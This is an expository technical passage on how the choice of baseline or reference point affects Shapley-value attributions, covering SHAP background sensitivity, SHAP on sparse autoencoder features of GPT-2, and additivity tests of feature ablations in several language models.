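Many researchers use zero to represent a missing input. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) object in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that an input whose actual value is zero, such as a patient's blood sugar of 0, can then never receive credit.

Recoding the data changes what zero means, as in the shift test. Chen and colleagues give two equivalent linear models, one that codes men as 0 and one that codes them as 1. With a zero baseline, being male gets a credit of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second. Using the average as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but the average represents a person who is half male and half female.

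Izzo and colleagues propose putting the baseline where the model's user would be undecided. If a bank approves loans with a score above 8, the baseline should score exactly 8. Many combinations of inputs score 8, so the method also sets every input that raises the score to the same quantile p of its own distribution, and every input that lowers the score to quantile 1 − p.

For example, let the score be 2x₁ − x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10. The baseline is then (10p, 10(1 − p)). When p is 0.6, this is the point (6, 4), which scores 8. An applicant at (9, 5) scores 13, and the credits are +6 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. They add up to 5, the margin by which the applicant passed, which is useful to anyone who has to justify the decision. An input of zero can now receive credit, but x₁ receives none when it is exactly 6, so the objection to a zero baseline also applies to this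 one, at a different value.

The evidence that the neutral baseline ranks inputs better is mixed. Izzo and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked inputs with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much worse it performed. Averaging over background data did best on artificial datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on a sample of credit card customers. The neutral baseline was also the only one for which the network's confidence always fell steadily to zero as they removed inputs. This result partly follows from how the baseline is defined, since they had set the threshold at a probability of 50%. The computation needed to find the baseline also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

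The method doesn't carry over easily to dictionary features. Its proof assumes that each input varies continuously, whereas a sparse feature is nearly always exactly zero. If every feature fires on 1% of tokens, all of them are zero for every p between 1% and 99%. The search would return the zero baseline over that whole range, whether or not the output at that baseline was near a threshold.

Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral baseline always exists, and Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) say in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* that tabular data rarely contain one. Both seem right. Because of their doubt, Chen and colleagues prefer to average over background data, but those data then become the reference point. If they include only older men, the credits explain how a patient differs from older men.

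### How results change with the background

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how stable such averages are in SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They kept the model and the input fixed, drew 100 background examples at random, and repeated this five times. For one loan applicant, the three most important inputs in one run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

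To see how common this was, they compared pairs of runs on four datasets and counted how often the top three inputs differed by more than a reference level derived from randomly perturbed rankings. With a neural network designed for tables, this happened in 24% of comparisons for income data, 28% for a small credit dataset, 30% for a small diabetes dataset, and 49% for a large dataset called Give Me Some Credit. In that dataset, even the most important input differed in 42.9% of comparisons.

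The credits themselves hardly changed, and almost no pair of runs differed by more than the reference level on the usual measure of distance. Many inputs had similar credits, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Hwang and colleagues caution that some of the variation may come from other random steps in the estimation. But Give Me Some Credit has only ten inputs, and the budget covered all 1,024 coalitions, so the background is the likely cause there.

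Condensing the background into a few cluster centres made the runs agree with each other much better, but moved the results away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the same dataset, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random backgrounds. The clusters define a different average, so the method consistently measures each input's contribution from a slightly different baseline.

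By contrast, *RelShap* (2026) says that the choice of background has a negligible effect unless its distribution differs substantially from that of the training data, and gives this as a reason to treat the choice as a matter of design. It refers to two large collections, the training set and the full dataset. Its claim is compatible with the results of Hwang and colleagues, since two large samples from one population can agree closely even when two samples of 100 do not.

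How much Shapley values change with the background also depends on the estimation method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) varied the background ten times on time series and found that KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, was the most sensitive of the six methods compared. The paper's own method, which assigns credit to groups of related inputs, was consistently stable. However, the comparison used one test case from each of four datasets, and adding up credits within a group can hide changes in the credit given to individual inputs.

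Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight definitions of an absent input while keeping the data, models and estimation procedure the same. Rankings from a zero baseline did not align with those from background data, although the two main ways of sampling the background agreed. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, no definition reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, but the choice of definition did affect how clear they found the explanations. Compared with the average explanation, the odds of a better clarity rating were 0.57 times as high with a zero baseline and 1.52 times as high when each absent input was drawn independently from the data.

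### Background averages and silent features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to features of a 32,768-feature SAE on GPT-2 small. They trained classifiers to predict from the feature values whether a film review was positive, and explained the classifiers' outputs relative to 100 background reviews. They then tested SHAP's attributions in GPT-2 itself by ablating or steering features and measuring its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

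The Shapley values measured each feature against its background average, while the ablations measured it against zero. In the linear classifier, a feature with weight w and value z has a Shapley value of w(z − z̄), where z̄ is its background average. A silent feature (z = 0) therefore has a Shapley value of −w z̄, even though ablating it changes nothing. For individual reviews, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's Shapley value and the size of its ablation effect was 0.41. Among active features alone it was 0.20, so much of the agreement came from the difference between active and silent features.

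Credits averaged over all the reviews did not predict the direction in which steering a feature would push GPT-2. The correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the classifier's weights. This is unsurprising for a linear classifier, because z − z̄ averages close to zero over many reviews, and the sign of that average depends largely on which 100 reviews are in the background. The weights avoid this problem because they don't depend on a baseline.

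In another test, they edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a phrase expressing sentiment, the credits separated changed features from unchanged ones fairly well, with a score of 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.520. The reference point probably explains much of this gap. A feature that the deletion switched off gets the same credit as on any other sentence where it is inactive, so its credit doesn't show that the deletion changed it.

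Using the original sentence as the baseline would reveal the change, but Xie and Al-Moubayed ruled that out because the credits would then be proportional to the change they were supposed to detect. That is a good reason in a test of the method, but the original sentence is still the natural baseline for someone who wants to know what a deletion did.

### Removing features in combination

Shapley values differ from single ablations only if features interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much they do. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, and removed different subsets of them. If S is the subset they keep, z_i a feature's value and d_i its direction, the activation vector becomes

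x(S) = x − Σ z_i d_i, summed over the selected features outside S

Everything else stays in place, including the other active features and the reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 features gives back x exactly. g(S) is a single number measured after running the rest of the model, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form.

There are 65,536 subsets of 16 features, so they sampled 384. They used 256 of them to fit an additive model, which predicts g(S) as a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature kept, and the other 128 to test it. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in g that the best additive model a leaves unexplained:

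residual = E[(g(S) − a(S))²] / Var(g(S))

It is zero if the effects are additive. Ma and colleagues estimated it for six tasks in three language models. The table gives the median over 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations of task and model.

| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
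| Gendered pronouns | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Factual recall | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Indirect objects | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The additive model therefore explains roughly 92–98% of the variation. These are fairly late layers, so less of the network remains in which features can interact. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, the residual was 26.6% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24.

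To test whether the dictionary contributed to this, they replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space and add up to the same total, so keeping them all still gives x and removing them all still gives the same stripped vector. The average squared size of the edits is also the same. The learned features had a lower residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings, though the gap varied. On the first 100 prompts in Mistral-7B, the residual for agreement was 2.2% with the learned features and 12.0% with the mixtures, but for comparing numbers it was 6.5% and 6.6%.

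Both sets of directions have the same reference point, so that point can't explain the difference. The features may do better partly because only a few of the 16 matter on a given prompt. If the output depends on one feature alone, that feature is either present or absent, and an additive model fits perfectly. The mixtures set that feature to many intermediate amounts, so any nonlinearity in its effect shows up. A good dictionary should concentrate an effect in one feature, but that isn't the same as combining several effects additively.

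### Why removing half looks more additive

In nine of the settings, Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting only half of each removed contribution, and the residual fell in eight. They conclude that smaller edits bring the model's response closer to additive.

The halving can equally be described as a changed reference point, because a "removed" feature now goes to z/2 instead of zero. The product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) shows how much this can matter:

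| Baseline | Outputs with neither, x₁, x₂ and both present | Additivity residual |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 33% |
| (1, 1.5), half of each value | 1.5, 3, 3, 6 | 5.3% |
| (1, 4) | 4, 8, 3, 6 | 1.7% |

Every row uses the same function and input. The part that no additive model can capture is proportional to (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), the product of the two distances from the baseline, so it shrinks quickly as the baseline approaches the input. A low residual therefore depends on both the features and the baseline.

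A lower residual does not make z/2 the better reference. Any smooth function is approximately additive if the baseline is close enough to the input, but then there is little left to explain. A feature set to half its value also still carries information to later layers about how active it was, so this replacement, unlike mean ablation, fails Li and Janson's condition that an ablation should carry no information about the input.

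The number of features also matters, because removing more of them takes the stripped vector further from x. In a smaller model, Gemma-3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 4.6% with 6 features to 8.7% with 20.

Additions can also behave differently from removals. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, spread over 16 layers, added them in different combinations, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions. An additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. The difference from the removal results may come from using the unedited model as the reference point, but the directions, layers and measured output also differed.

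None of this is a Shapley calculation, which would weight the subsets differently. Ma and colleagues keep each feature with a probability of one half, so most of their subsets contain about eight. For any given feature, between 5 and 10 of the other 15 are present 88% of the time. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so those sizes would get only 37.5% of the weight. Ma and colleagues chose a probability of one half because the variation then splits neatly into parts due to single features, pairs and larger groups. Their residual also measures how well any set of individual credits could describe the model's behaviour, but it doesn't assign those credits.

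If features combine additively, each one adds the same amount to every coalition, so Shapley values agree with any other way of averaging over coalitions. A residual of a few percent suggests that, for these edits, the choice of averaging rule makes little difference overall. The choice of reference point still matters, because even in a perfectly additive model a feature's credit depends on how far it is from its baseline.

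### Rebuilding from the retained features alone

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, suggest a different way to leave SAE features out. They encode the activation vector, set every feature outside the coalition to zero, and decode what remains. Ma and colleagues decided against rebuilding the vector from the retained features because this discards the reconstruction error and the features outside the selected set.

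The ReLU version of the small dictionary with features "right", "left" and "up" shows the difference. With the centre at (4, 3), the point Q = (5, 4) activates "right" and "up" at 0.5 each, which leaves a reconstruction error of (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the model multiplies the two coordinates.

| Features kept | Everything else held fixed | Rebuilt, with the centre | Rebuilt, without the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
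| None | (4.5, 3.5) | (4, 3) | (0, 0) |
| "Right" | (5, 3.5) | (4.5, 3) | (0.5, 0) |
| "Up" | (4.5, 4) | (4, 3.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Both | (5, 4) | (4.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| **Credit of "right"** | 1.875 | 1.625 | 0.125 |

An absent feature has a value of zero in all three columns, but the credits differ because the rest of the activation vector differs. In the first column, the credits account for the difference between the actual output and the output without the two features. In the second, they account for the difference between the output for the reconstruction and the output at the centre, so they leave out whatever the error contributes. In the third, the model runs near the zero vector, where a product changes very little. The second column is the more likely reading of the proposal because a decoder normally adds the centre back, but a formula that sums only the features' contributions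 gives the third.

To find redundant features, Zheng and Raskutti also replace the average in the Shapley value with a minimum, so a feature counts as important only if it adds something to every coalition. In one of their examples, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known, but their Shapley values are still 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for X₃. With the minimum, X₁ and X₂ get 0 and X₃ gets 1.

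This works if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Zheng and Raskutti argue that SAE features should roughly satisfy this condition, but acknowledge that interactions could violate it. They do not test it experimentally on SAEs.

The product x₁x₂ breaks the condition when the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Each variable adds 0 alone and 6 once the other is present, so both have a minimum contribution of 0 and look redundant, although the output depends on both. With a baseline of (1, 4), x₁ adds 4 when x₂ is 4 and 3 when x₂ is 3, so its minimum is 3 and it counts as important. Whether the method keeps x₁ therefore depends on the baseline.
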